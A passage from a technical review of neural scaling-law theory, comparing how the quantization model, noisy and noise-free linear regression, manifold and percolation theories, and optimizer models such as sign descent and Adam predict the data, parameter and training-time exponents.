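for large $D$, provided that $g$ falls faster than the total does. In a version of Nam and colleagues' model, for instance, a skill with half the examples it needs already reaches 29 per cent of its full strength, although their real networks were more abrupt. The same calculation applies to steps if progress on a quantum depends only on $Sp_k$. So even a precise measurement of $\alpha_D = \alpha_S$ would leave open whether networks learn in discrete steps. It would support a more modest claim, that both kinds of shortage depend on frequency in the same way.

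### Two ways to get different exponents

Suppose now that the requirements grow as different powers of rarity, with $D_k \propto p_k^{-a}$ and $S_k \propto p_k^{-b}$. (Here $a$ and $b$ are powers, not the losses of the earlier derivation.) The number of quanta learned is proportional to $D^{1/(a(\alpha+1))}$ when data are the limit and to $S^{1/(b(\alpha+1))}$ when steps are. Hence

$$\alpha_D = \frac{\alpha}{a(\alpha+1)}, \qquad \alpha_S = \frac{\alpha}{b(\alpha+1)},$$

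and the exponents are equal only if $a = b$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, $a = 1$ and $b = 1.2$, the data exponent would be 0.286 and the training-time exponent 0.238.

Either power could plausibly differ from 1. Nam and colleagues speculate that a network may treat a few examples of a rare skill as noise in the more common ones, so that rare skills need more examples than common ones. That would make $a$ greater than 1. Rare skills might also be more intricate, but if an intricate skill needs more examples and more steps by the same factor, $a$ and $b$ rise together and the exponents stay equal. The exponents would differ if something affected one requirement more than the other, such as an optimizer that speeds up the learning of rare skills in particular.

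The exponents can also separate if some quanta save more loss per use than others. If the saving falls with rank as $k^{-\delta}$, the reducible loss after $n$ quanta is proportional to $n^{-(\alpha+\delta)}$ instead of $n^{-\alpha}$. The number of examples in the training set that use a quantum still depends on its frequency alone, and $n$ still grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$. But an example on which there is little to gain probably has a small gradient as well. If the gradient for a quantum is proportional to its frequency times its saving, the time to learn it grows as $k^{\alpha+1+\delta}$. The result is

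$$\alpha_D = \frac{\alpha+\delta}{\alpha+1}, \qquad \alpha_S = \frac{\alpha+\delta}{\alpha+1+\delta}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the data exponent $\alpha_D$ is 0.357 and the training-time exponent $\alpha_S$ is 0.333. If rare quanta reduce the loss more, with $\delta = -0.1$, the exponents are 0.214 and 0.231, respectively. The parameter exponent $\alpha_N$ is $\alpha+\delta$ here, so $\alpha_S = \alpha_N/(\alpha_N+1)$ still holds, but the corresponding formula for $\alpha_D$ does not.

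How strongly gradients depend on the saving is uncertain. In Nam and colleagues' model, a skill's learning speed is proportional to the size of the output it must produce, while the squared-error loss it saves is proportional to the square of that size. If the size varied between skills, speed would be proportional to frequency times the square root of the saving, apart from a logarithmic factor. The denominator of $\alpha_S$ would become $\alpha+1+\delta/2$, and the gap between the exponents would be about half as large. With either dependence, a modest $\delta$ separates the exponents by only a few per cent, which would be hard to detect in noisy measurements. A difference between $a$ and $b$ as large as $\delta$ would have a somewhat larger effect.

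### Why training time cannot keep the steeper exponent

The powers $a$ and $b$ are not entirely independent. In a single pass at constant batch size $B$, a network sees $BS$ distinct examples in $S$ steps. Those examples are themselves a training set of size $D = BS$. If fewer than $\tau$ of them use a quantum, the network cannot have learned it, however well the optimizer works. The number of quanta learned in $S$ steps therefore cannot exceed the number learnable from $BS$ unique examples, and the loss cannot be lower than the loss at which that dataset would bottom out. Two power laws can respect this limit indefinitely only if

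$$\alpha_S \le \alpha_D.$$

Call this inequality the coverage bound, because it comes from how many examples of each quantum the network has seen. In terms of the powers above, $b$ must be at least $a$. A better optimizer might reduce $T$, and for a while it might reduce $b$ as well, but it cannot supply examples that the network has not yet seen. (A batch size that grows with the length of training would loosen the bound.)

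Much of this follows from the definitions. $\alpha_D$ allows as many passes over the data as help, so the best achievable loss on $D$ examples is at most the loss after a single pass with the same optimizer. The quantization model also treats $\tau$ as a property of the skill, which means no optimizer can lower it.

The bound applies to the long run, which may be far away. When a network trains in a single pass, it may have seen many more than $\tau$ examples of a quantum by the time it learns it. Suppose that for the most used quantum this surplus is a factor of ten, and that $\alpha = 0.4$, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.8$. The surplus shrinks with rank as $k^{-0.28}$ and runs out after about 3,700 quanta. A hundredfold surplus would last for about 14 million quanta. Until the surplus runs out, $\alpha_S$ is 0.357, which is higher than the $\alpha_D$ of 0.286. After that, coverage is the tighter limit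 and the two exponents agree. The case of $\delta = -0.1$ has to end in the same way, with $\alpha_S$ falling from 0.231 to 0.214.

The experiments on multitask sparse parity were far from this limit. Michaud and colleagues trained for 200,000 steps with batches of 20,000 examples, so even the rarest of their 500 puzzles appeared on average slightly more than once per step. Their measured power of 0.81 is therefore compatible with the bound, but that power could not persist if one kept adding rarer puzzles without enlarging the batch.

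Nothing stops $\alpha_S$ from being permanently lower than $\alpha_D$. In that case a single pass would leave more and more of the information in its data unused as the dataset grew, and repetition would become more and more valuable. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, studied this value directly. Their "effective reuse rate" is the factor by which a dataset would have to grow for a single pass to match several passes over the original. If the highest attainable rate grows as $D^g$, the best loss on $D$ examples equals the single-pass loss on about $D^{1+g}$, and so

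$$\alpha_D = (1+g)\,\alpha_S.$$

The exponents are equal if $g$ is zero. It is zero in a formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted to language models in 2023, where unlimited repetition of a dataset is equivalent to having at most about 16 times as much unique data, regardless of the dataset's size. It is also zero in the quantization model, where the maximum factor is the number of examples of a quantum that a single pass needs, divided by $\tau$.

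Yan and colleagues proved that the maximum can grow. They analysed stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate on linear regression, where the model predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs. With a fixed number of features that all vary appreciably, the maximum grows as $\log D$, which makes $g$ zero in the limit. But for a class of data in which the features follow Zipf's law, it grows as a power of $D$, so $g$ is positive and the data exponent is larger than the training-time exponent. A power law in the data therefore does not guarantee that the two exponents are equal, even in linear regression.

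In the case with logarithmic growth, Yan and colleagues attribute the logarithm to the constant learning rate, and show that a suitable decay during training would keep the reuse rate below a fixed ceiling. They also trained language models on up to 200 billion repeated tokens, and found that the number of epochs at which repetition stops helping grows linearly with $\log D$. If the maximum reuse rate were proportional to $\log D$, the loss curve for unique data would be about 5 per cent steeper than the single-pass curve at a billion tokens, and the difference would slowly vanish as datasets grew.

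## Do other theories that start from the structure of data predict the same equality?

Many theories of neural scaling build on linear regression, whose error can fall as a power law in parameters, data and training steps even though it only adjusts weights and does not acquire skills. Some versions of linear regression predict that $\alpha_D$ and $\alpha_S$ are equal, and others do not. Other theories start from the geometry of the inputs or the statistics of text, and most of these do not model training time.

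### Modes instead of skills

A linear model predicts a number as a weighted sum of features of the input. Theorists usually choose features that are uncorrelated across the data and call them eigenmodes. Lavie and colleagues give the example of fitting a curve with Legendre polynomials, a standard set of polynomials of increasing degree. In their usual form, the high-degree polynomials vary less over the data than the low-degree ones, so gradient descent fits the low-degree part of the curve first and uses the high-degree polynomials only to fit what remains.

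The gradient for a mode's weight is proportional to the mode's variance, $\lambda_k$. With learning rate $\eta$, $S$ steps of gradient descent therefore multiply the error in that weight by roughly $e^{-\eta\lambda_k S}$, so a mode with half the variance takes twice as long to learn. The quantization model assumes the same inverse relation between how often a quantum is used and how long it takes to learn.

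Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, solved a model of this kind in which parameters, data or training time can be the limit. They assume two power laws,

$$\lambda_k \propto k^{-v}, \qquad L_k \propto k^{-q},$$

where $L_k$ is the amount of loss that learning the $k$-th mode removes. Call $v$ the spectrum exponent and $q$ the target exponent. After $S$ steps, the model has learned roughly the first $S^{1/v}$ modes, and the loss that remains is the tail of the second power law:

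$$L - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k > S^{1/v}} k^{-q} \propto S^{-(q-1)/v}.$$

A model with $N$ parameters can represent only about $N$ modes. A dataset of $D$ examples gives $D$ equations, enough to determine the weights of about $D$ modes. Both limits therefore leave the same tail, and without noise in the labels

$$\alpha_N = \alpha_D = q-1, \qquad \alpha_S = \frac{q-1}{v}.$$

For very easy targets, with $q > 2v+1$, the parameter and data exponents are capped at $2v$, but Bordelon and colleagues say that natural data rarely meet this condition. Their simulations with $q = 1.5$ and $v = 1.25$ confirmed the asymmetry. For those values, the exponent is 0.5 for parameters and data and 0.4 for time.

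### Dense and sparse features

To compare this with the quantization model, let the $k$-th mode stand for the $k$-th quantum, with variance $p_k$ and a loss contribution also proportional to $p_k$. Then $v = q = \alpha+1$, and the exponents become

$$\alpha_N = \alpha, \qquad \alpha_D = \alpha, \qquad \alpha_S = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+1}.$$

The parameter and time exponents match those of Michaud and colleagues, but the data exponent does not. With $\alpha = 0.4$, it is 0.4 instead of 0.286. Repeating the data would then become more useful as datasets grew, because learning all $D$ modes that a dataset can determine takes about $D^{\alpha+1}$ steps, or $D^{\alpha}$ passes at constant batch size. For a million examples, this is about 250 passes, ignoring constant factors.

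The theories disagree because they make different assumptions about how much each example reveals. In the linear models that theorists usually solve, every example has some value for every mode, so every label carries a little information about every weight. Quanta, however, are sparse, meaning that each example involves only a few of them. A sentence about cooking, for example, contains nothing that would help a network learn where a particular physicist works.

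A linear model can have sparse features too. Suppose exactly one feature of each input equals one, the $k$-th with probability $p_k$, and the rest are zero. The average product of two different features is then zero and the average square of the $k$-th is $p_k$, just as for dense features with mean zero and variance $p_k$. With fresh data and a small learning rate, the average course of training depends only on these averages, so $\alpha_S$ is $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ in both cases. On a fixed dataset, however, each sparse example determines one weight and does not affect the others, so the fitted model is equivalent to Hutter's learner, with $\alpha_D = \alpha/(\alpha+1)$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, ten thousand examples determine the weights of about ten thousand dense features but only about 320 sparse ones.

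The equality fails for dense features without noise but holds for sparse ones with the same spectrum, so a dataset's spectrum alone is not enough to predict $\alpha_D$. Sparse features are zero on nearly every example, which makes them far from Gaussian (bell-curve). Results derived for Gaussian features may therefore not apply to them, though such results often apply to other distributions.

### How noisy labels restore the smaller exponent

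Dense features can also give $\alpha_D = \alpha/(\alpha+1)$ if the labels are noisy. *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* (Cui, Loureiro and colleagues, 2021) shows that two seemingly contradictory sets of data exponents for kernel regression are both right, under different assumptions. Kernel regression is linear regression on features defined by a measure of similarity between inputs. Classical statistical papers assumed noisy labels and a well-tuned penalty on large weights, whereas newer papers assumed no noise and reported larger exponents.

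A balance between two errors explains the difference. Suppose that the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. Estimating a weight from $D$ noisy labels adds an error of about $\sigma^2/D$ to the loss, and leaving the mode out costs $L_k$. The model should therefore fit modes only up to the rank $n$ at which

$$L_n = \frac{\sigma^2}{D}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad n \propto D^{1/q}, \qquad \alpha_D = \frac{q-1}{q}.$$

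For $q = \alpha+1$ this is $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. The condition has the same form as $Dp_n = \tau$ in the quantization model. If each mode $k$ reduces the loss by $\Delta p_k$, the condition becomes $Dp_n = \sigma^2/\Delta$, so the noise divided by the loss reduction per use corresponds to the example threshold $\tau$. A learner of dense features thus needs a minimum number of examples per mode for a statistical reason, even though nothing about the mode is discrete.

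Two conditions apply. The penalty on large weights must have the right strength at each dataset size, since without any penalty the noise eventually stops the error from falling. The dataset must also be large enough for the noise to matter. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the exponent changes from $\alpha$ to $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ at around $\sigma^{-2/\alpha}$ examples. For $\alpha = 0.4$, that is about 100,000 examples if $\sigma$ is 0.1, but about ten billion if $\sigma$ is 0.01. An experiment could therefore measure a perfectly straight line with the steeper slope and miss the change. Text is probably too unpredictable for its noise to be that small. (Language models minimise cross-entropy and not squared error, however, so the comparison is loose.)

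### A proved case of unequal exponents

Whether noise makes the exponents equal depends on $v$ as well as $q$. Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, analysed stochastic gradient descent with noisy labels, both for a single pass and for repeated passes over the same examples. If $v \ge q$, then up to logarithmic factors

$$\alpha_S = \frac{q-1}{v}, \qquad \alpha_D = \frac{q-1}{q}.$$

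Repetition therefore gives a better exponent than a single pass whenever $v$ is greater than $q$. A single pass then ends before the model has learned all the modes the data could support. A repeated example is as good as a fresh one for about $D^{v/q-1}$ passes, after which fitting noise begins to cancel the gains. With $v = 2$ and $q = 1.5$, this gives about ten passes for a thousand examples and a hundred for a million, and the predicted exponents are 0.25 for one pass and 0.33 for many. Lin and colleagues found exponents close to these in simulations with 10,000 underlying features and a model of 1,000 parameters.

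The data and training-time exponents are equal when $q-1 < v < q$. In this range, as training proceeds, modes become learnable faster than the data can support them. One pass over the data with a suitably reduced learning rate reaches the exponent $(q-1)/q$, and repeating the data cannot improve it.

The case that corresponds to quanta, $v = q = \alpha+1$, lies exactly on the border. There, repetition does not improve the exponent, and

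$$\alpha_N = \alpha, \qquad \alpha_D = \alpha_S = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+1}.$$

Noisy linear regression thus reproduces all three exponents of the quantization model even though it learns every mode gradually, so finding these exponents in a neural network would not distinguish between the two theories.

A measured gap between the exponents might be more informative than equality. In the earlier example where rare quanta save more loss per use ($\alpha = 0.4$, with savings that grow as $k^{0.1}$), the quantization model gave an $\alpha_D$ of 0.214 and, for a while, an $\alpha_S$ of 0.231. In noisy linear regression the two values are swapped, so $\alpha_D$ is larger. The speed at which a linear model learns a mode depends only on the mode's variance, but the amount of data it needs depends on how much the mode contributes relative to the noise. The sign of the gap could therefore distinguish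 the two theories if we knew how savings vary with rarity.

### Fixed features and learned features

Linear models are relevant to neural networks mainly because an extremely wide network, scaled in the standard way, behaves like one. Its parameters barely move during training, so its features are effectively fixed from the start. Lavie and colleagues call this the lazy regime and point out that real networks often operate far from it.

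Bordelon and colleagues measured $v \approx 2.0$ and $q \approx 1.15$ for a linearised image classifier that had to tell animate from inanimate objects. With these values, the formulas give a training-time exponent $\alpha_S$ of 0.075 and a data exponent $\alpha_D$ of 0.15 without label noise or 0.13 with it, so the equality would fail in either case. Bordelon and colleagues also used the two measurements to predict how the linearised network's loss would fall with compute, and the prediction fitted very well. But ordinary networks, which adapt their features during training, improved faster than the theory predicted.

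In a follow-up, *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), the same three researchers estimated the size of this effect. If the loss falls as $S^{-\beta}$ with fixed features and $\beta$ is below 1, learned features raise the exponent to about

$$\frac{2\beta}{1+\beta},$$

which is nearly double for small $\beta$. (A cruder approximation gives $\beta(2-\beta)$.) The value for quanta with $\alpha = 0.4$ would rise from 0.286 to 0.444, higher even than the noise-free data exponent of 0.4. Since $\alpha_S$ cannot stay above $\alpha_D$ at constant batch size, such a rate could last only if feature learning raised the data exponent too. For sparse quanta that each need a minimum number of examples, it could not last at all.

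### Smooth functions on a manifold

A different family of theories starts from the geometry of the data. Natural images have many thousands of pixel values but occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel patterns. One can treat that part as a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan explained scaling by how finely a network can approximate a smooth function on such a manifold, and Bahri and colleagues extended the idea. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, summarises their mechanism and then combines it with quanta.

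Suppose that the manifold has $m$ dimensions and that the network divides it into $N$ cells. Each cell is about $N^{-1/m}$ wide. If the network treats the function as constant within a cell, its error is proportional to the width, and its squared error to $N^{-2/m}$. If it fits a straight slope in each cell, as networks built from the common ReLU activation function do, the squared error is proportional to $N^{-4/m}$. In general,

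$$\alpha_N = \frac{c}{m},$$

where $c$ is 2 for constant pieces and 4 for linear ones, or larger if the function is unusually simple. The same argument applies to data, because the distance from a new input to the nearest of $D$ training examples shrinks as $D^{-1/m}$. Hence $\alpha_D = c/m$ as well. An exponent of 0.076 would require a manifold of about 53 dimensions when $c$ is 4.

Maloney and colleagues (2022) derived a similar symmetry between parameters and data without using cells. They assumed that a set of hidden features with a power-law spectrum generates the data, then calculated the loss of a linear model trained on random combinations of those features. According to Bordelon and colleagues, earlier theories of fully trained models, including those by Bahri and colleagues and by Maloney and colleagues, gave the same exponent for parameters and data.

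These theories describe networks that have finished training, so they cannot confirm or refute $\alpha_D = \alpha_S$. They do conflict with the quantization model on $\alpha_N$, which Michaud and colleagues expect to be larger than $\alpha_D$. The difference would be easy to see for large exponents. If $\alpha_N$ were 1, $\alpha_D$ would be 1 under the manifold theories and 0.5 under the quantization model.

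### Clusters of inputs as quanta

Brill aims to derive the power law that Michaud and colleagues assume, and to find the conditions under which quanta or manifolds govern scaling. The approach uses percolation theory, the study of the clusters that form when sites on a grid are filled at random.

Brill pictures all possible inputs as points on a grid with many dimensions. He links neighbouring points if the same function gives the right output for both. Because the encoding of inputs is mostly arbitrary relative to the task, he treats the links as random. A cluster of linked points is then a set of inputs that one skill, or quantum, can handle. If links are sparse, there are many separate clusters. Above a critical density, one giant cluster contains most of the linked points, and the problem becomes approximating a single function on a manifold.

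On a grid of at least six dimensions at the critical density, the number of clusters of size $s$ falls as $s^{-5/2}$, and each large cluster has an intrinsic dimension of four. Brill concludes that the size of the $k$-th largest cluster falls as $k^{-2}$. Use frequencies would then also fall as $k^{-2}$, which would fix $\alpha$ at 1.

The step from sizes to ranks is doubtful. A cluster's rank is the number of clusters at least as large, but Brill takes it to be proportional to the share of points in those clusters. Counting clusters instead gives sizes that fall as $k^{-2/3}$. Those frequencies would fall too slowly for the quantization model, since their sum grows without limit as more clusters are added. Brill's simulated datasets do follow $k^{-2}$, because he grew each cluster from a chosen starting point, which favours large clusters in the same way as his formula. The simulations therefore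 test what follows from the distribution, but not whether the distribution is correct.

What follows from it is useful even if $\alpha$ is not 1. A network in Brill's model learns each cluster's function gradually, with a loss that falls as the power $-c/m$ of the number of examples from that cluster. If the functions are easy to approximate, most of the remaining loss comes from clusters that the training set has missed, and the data exponent is that of the quantization model. If they are hard, most of the loss comes from a coarse fit to the large clusters. The slower process determines the exponents in the long run:

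$$\alpha_N = \min\left(\alpha, \frac{c}{m}\right), \qquad \alpha_D = \min\left(\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+1}, \frac{c}{m}\right).$$

For $\alpha = 1$, $m = 4$ and a ReLU network, $c/m$ is 1 and the data exponent is 0.5. Brill tested his formulas with a form of nearest-neighbour regression, for which $c/m$ is 0.5. This value is on the border between the two cases for data, and on the manifold side of the border for parameters. The losses matched his predictions over 50 random repetitions, but the experiments involved no neural networks and did not reach the conditions where both exponents match the quantization model's.

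The Chinchilla experiments gave a data exponent of 0.28 in the original fit and 0.37 in a later reanalysis. Brill compares these values with his 0.5 and suggests that language models could still learn more efficiently from data. But the Chinchilla exponents come from single-pass training, so they may reflect $\alpha_S$. Brill acknowledges that his theory does not include training dynamics or predict single-epoch scaling.

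### A theorem that inherits the quanta exponents

*Olmo Hybrid* contains a theorem, "Expressivity-Aware Scaling Laws", that also gives $\alpha_N = \alpha$ and $\alpha_D = \alpha/(\alpha+1)$. The theorem extends the quantization model, so it is not independent support for that model. It adds a distinction between tasks that an architecture can express exactly and tasks that it can only approximate, for example with a large lookup table.

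Suppose that a fraction $\epsilon$ of tasks is inexpressible. An expressible task needs $T$ relevant tokens and lowers the loss by $\Delta$ per use, while an inexpressible one needs $T' \ge T$ tokens and lowers it by $\Delta' \le \Delta$. The theorem gives

$$L(D) - L_\infty \propto \left[(1-\epsilon)\,\Delta\,T^{\alpha/(\alpha+1)} + \epsilon\,\Delta'\,T'^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+1)}\right] D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}.$$

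Only the factor in brackets depends on the architecture. If one task in five is inexpressible and needs ten times as many tokens but brings the same savings, and $\alpha = 0.4$, the reducible loss is about 19 per cent higher at every dataset size. Making up for that would take 1.8 times as much data, but the slope would be the same. This assumes that expressibility is independent of rank. If rare tasks were more often inexpressible, the gap between architectures would change with scale and could bend the curve.

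The theorem is part of a project that compares transformers with hybrids, which mix attention with recurrent layers. The hybrids needed less data, but it was unclear whether they also used parameters better or had a lower irreducible loss. A version of the recurrent layer thought to be less expressive scaled almost as well as the full one, which does not fit the explanation well. *Olmo Hybrid* warns against relying on the exact exponents and gives no exponent for training steps.

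### Exponents from the statistics of text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict $\alpha_D$ for language models from two measurable properties of a text. They propose that more data helps mainly by letting a model use words from further back in the text.

One property is how much an extra stretch of context could help an ideal reader. Let $H_n$ be the lowest possible loss on the next token, given the previous $n$ tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues find that

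$$H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma}.$$

The other is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance between them. They compute how often each pair of tokens occurs $n$ positions apart, subtract what chance would produce, and find that the strongest pattern in the resulting table shrinks as $n^{-\beta}$. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one for feature learning.)

In a text of $D$ tokens, sampling noise in such a table is about $D^{-1/2}$. A model cannot detect a link weaker than that, so the longest useful context, $n^*$, satisfies

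$$(n^*)^{-\beta} \propto D^{-1/2}, \qquad n^* \propto D^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

If the model quickly learns to make good use of any context it can detect, the remaining loss is $H_{n^*} - H_\infty$, and therefore

$$\alpha_D = \frac{\gamma}{2\beta}.$$

They applied this to TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and to WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Predicted $\alpha_D$ |
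|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, ten times as much text lengthens the useful context by a factor of 3.7, which reduces the remaining loss to about 65 per cent of its previous value. To test the predictions, Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers from scratch, with neither model size nor compute limiting the loss. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the measured exponents overlapped the predicted range for fits to as many as ten of the first twelve dataset sizes on TinyStories and for all eight on WikiText.

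A second test is harder to pass by luck. The theory implies that the loss after $n$ tokens of context, multiplied by $n^{\gamma}$, should depend on $D$ only through $D/n^{2\beta}$. When the researchers plotted the losses this way for many values of $n$, the curves roughly overlapped. They also checked that, for contexts of up to 12 tokens, the model's loss approached its limit faster than the overall loss fell, as the theory requires.

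Nobody can compute $H_n$ from raw text for long contexts, so the paper estimates $\gamma$ from the losses of trained models. The estimates agreed across architectures, which suggests that $\gamma$ is a property of the text, but they still depend partly on neural networks. For the LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, the curves lined up best with a $\beta$ of 0.6 to 0.7, outside the measured range. The useful context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas current language models can read hundreds of thousands.

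This theory somewhat resembles the quantization model, with distance in place of rank. Links at each distance become useful once the dataset passes a threshold, and links at longer distances need more data and reduce the loss by less. But the threshold depends on the strength of a correlation, whereas in the quantization model it depends on how often a skill occurs. A link half as strong needs four times as much data. The quantization model could match the TinyStories exponent by setting $\alpha$ to 0.23, but no independent measurement fixes $\alpha$ in advance. Cagnetta and colleagues have such measurements for $\alpha_D$, but they don't predict how long a network takes to learn a link of a given length. Their success therefore supports a rival explanation of the data exponent but doesn't test whether that exponent equals the training-time exponent.

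A power law in the loss does not have to come from one in the data. Cagnetta and colleagues cite Barkeshli and colleagues (2026), who found power-law scaling on synthetic sequences with no explicit power-law structure, such as random walks on graphs.

### The predicted exponents side by side

In the table, $v$ and $q$ are the spectrum and target exponents, $m$ is the dimension of the manifold, and $c$ depends on how the network approximates functions. The formulas for linear and kernel regression omit logarithmic factors and the cap for very easy targets.

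| Theory | $\alpha_N$ | $\alpha_D$ | $\alpha_S$ | Is $\alpha_D = \alpha_S$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues, quantization model | $\alpha$ | $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ | $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ | Yes |
| Bordelon and colleagues, dense linear features, no label noise | $q-1$ | $q-1$ | $(q-1)/v$ | No, for $v > 1$ |
| Cui and colleagues, kernel regression, noisy labels | Not covered | $(q-1)/q$ | Not covered | Not covered |
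| Lin and colleagues, linear regression, noisy labels | $q-1$ | $(q-1)/q$ | $(q-1)/v$ if $v \ge q$, otherwise $(q-1)/q$ | Only if $v \le q$ |
| Sharma and Kaplan, Bahri and colleagues, manifolds | $c/m$ | $c/m$ | Not covered | Not covered |
| Maloney and colleagues, random features | Same as $\alpha_D$ | Same as $\alpha_N$ | Not covered | Not covered |
| Brill, percolation at the critical density | Smaller of $\alpha$ and $c/m$ | Smaller of $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ and $c/m$ | Not covered | Not covered |
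| *Olmo Hybrid*, quanta with limited expressivity | $\alpha$ | $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ | Not covered | Not covered |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, language statistics | Not covered | $\gamma/(2\beta)$ | Not covered | Not covered |

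## Can the optimizer or the loss function set the training-time exponent instead?

The quantization model's formula for $\alpha_S$ assumes plain gradient descent, under which the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often it occurs. Developers train language models with Adam and similar optimizers, which rescale the gradient and so weaken the link between frequency and learning speed. The cross-entropy loss may also slow training, regardless of how often each skill occurs. Either effect could change $\alpha_S$ without adding information to the dataset.

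### Why a rare skill may wait and then catch up

Sign descent shows the effect of rescaling most clearly. It moves every parameter by the same amount at each step and uses only the sign of the gradient to set the direction. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. If both cover only the current step, Adam is sign descent.

*Physics of Skill Learning* describes a network trained with Adam on two parity puzzles, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer puzzle took about twice as long to learn, whereas it would have taken ten times as long if learning times were proportional to $1/p_k$. The network made most of its progress on the rarer puzzle after it had finished learning the common one.

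Suppose both puzzles depend on the same parameters and have gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$. When $g_1$ is much larger, $g_1+g_2$ has the same sign as $g_1$ in nearly every coordinate, so a sign update nearly ignores the second puzzle. Once the network has learned the first puzzle, $g_1$ is close to zero and $g_2$ determines the signs. The step is as long as before, so the second puzzle now takes no longer than the first did. The total is two learning times whether the second puzzle is ten or a thousand times rarer. Under gradient descent, the two gradients add, and the rare puzzle makes slow progress from the start.

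This depends on the skills sharing parameters. *Physics of Skill Learning* illustrates this with four quadratic losses weighted 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Sign descent reduces all four at the same pace if each loss has its own parameter, but one after another if every loss depends on a mixture of all four parameters. Gradient descent behaves the same way in both cases. In the earlier argument for learning times of $1/p_k$, each quantum has its own parameters. Under those conditions, sign descent on very large batches would learn every quantum at once, and the loss would not be a power law in steps.

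### The Geometry, Resource and Domino models

*Physics of Skill Learning* proposes three models of this process, each simpler than the last. The Geometry model treats each skill as a direction in parameter space. The skill's level, $s_k$, is how far training has moved the parameters in that direction, and the loss is $\sum_k p_k(1-s_k)^2$. In simulations with two perpendicular directions and 1,000 parameters, the second skill's learning time grew roughly as $1/p_2$ under gradient descent. Under sign descent it levelled off at twice the first skill's time, and under Adam it was between the two.

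The Resource model drops the individual parameters and treats them as a pool, which skills share in proportion to their gradients. Let $u_k = 1-s_k$ be the part of skill $k$ that is still missing. Then

$$\frac{du_k}{dS} = -\eta\,\frac{p_k u_k}{\sum_j p_j u_j + w},$$

where $\eta$ is an effective learning rate and $w$ stands for updates that help no skill. In the simulations, $w$ rose with the learning rate and with gradient noise, and fell with larger batches. Changing the frequencies of the skills did not affect it.

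The Domino model is the special case with no waste and with each skill far more frequent than the next. The most frequent unlearned skill then receives the entire update, and each skill takes the same number of steps, $t_0$. After $S$ steps the network has learned $n = S/t_0$ skills. The reducible loss is still proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, so

$$L(S) - L_\infty \propto \left(\frac{S}{t_0}\right)^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha_S = \alpha.$$

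The Domino model also gives every skill a fixed number of parameters, so $\alpha_N = \alpha$ as in the quantization model. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the training-time exponent rises from 0.286 to 0.4.

Skills with power-law frequencies are not far apart in frequency, however. For $\alpha = 0.4$, the hundredth is only 1.4 per cent more frequent than the next. The Resource model shows that the Domino exponent does not need the large gaps. Its solution is $u_k = e^{-p_k x}$, where $x$ grows with training according to

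$$\eta S = \sum_k \left(1 - e^{-p_k x}\right) + wx.$$

The network has learned the skills for which $p_k$ is well above $1/x$, so their number $n$ is proportional to $x^{1/(\alpha+1)}$. The sum on the right is roughly proportional to $n$, and the waste term is roughly proportional to $n^{\alpha+1}$. Without waste, $n$ is proportional to $S$ for any power law. With a constant amount of waste, the waste term eventually dominates and $\alpha_S$ returns to $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. This happens when the unlearned skills' share of use frequency has dropped to about $w$. For $\alpha = 0.4$, the network reaches that point after learning roughly 180 skills if $w$ is 0.1, and roughly 58,000 if $w$ is 0.01. A learning rate that decays during training would delay the change.

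### Parity puzzles with different Adam settings

*Physics of Skill Learning* also tests four settings for the length of Adam's two averages on the 500 parity puzzles from the original experiments. One setting used no averaging, and the longest averaged squared gradients over about 10,000 steps. For the settings that performed best, the measured $\alpha_S$ tended to fall between the quantization prediction, $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, and the Domino prediction, $\alpha$. The learning times that Michaud and colleagues had measured, which scale as $p_k^{-0.81}$, also imply a value in this range (0.353 for $\alpha = 0.4$).

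The parameter exponent $\alpha_N$ tended to fall in the same range, although both models predict that it equals $\alpha$. It also depended on the optimizer, and was consistently lower with one short averaging setting than with Adam's usual setting. No setting produced $\alpha_S = \alpha_N = \alpha$.

*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) reports a much larger effect on $\alpha_N$ in linear regression on random features. The exponent rose from 0.12 with gradient descent to 0.31 with an optimizer that cancels the differences in variance between modes. But the second method solved the equations directly, while gradient descent had 2,000 steps at every model size, so its exponent of 0.12 may reflect unfinished training, which the definition of $\alpha_N$ excludes. Sign descent gave 0.08, with a margin of error of 0.19.

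With 1,000 skills whose frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly ($\alpha = 0$), the Geometry model's parameter exponent was 0.34. This matches the value found for the Chinchilla models, whereas the quantization and Domino models predict zero. However, their prediction assumes infinitely many skills. With only 1,000, learning them in order of frequency already gives a local steepness of 0.22 after ten skills and 0.43 after a hundred, so much of the match with Chinchilla could come from the limited number of skills.

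### Sign descent on a real vocabulary

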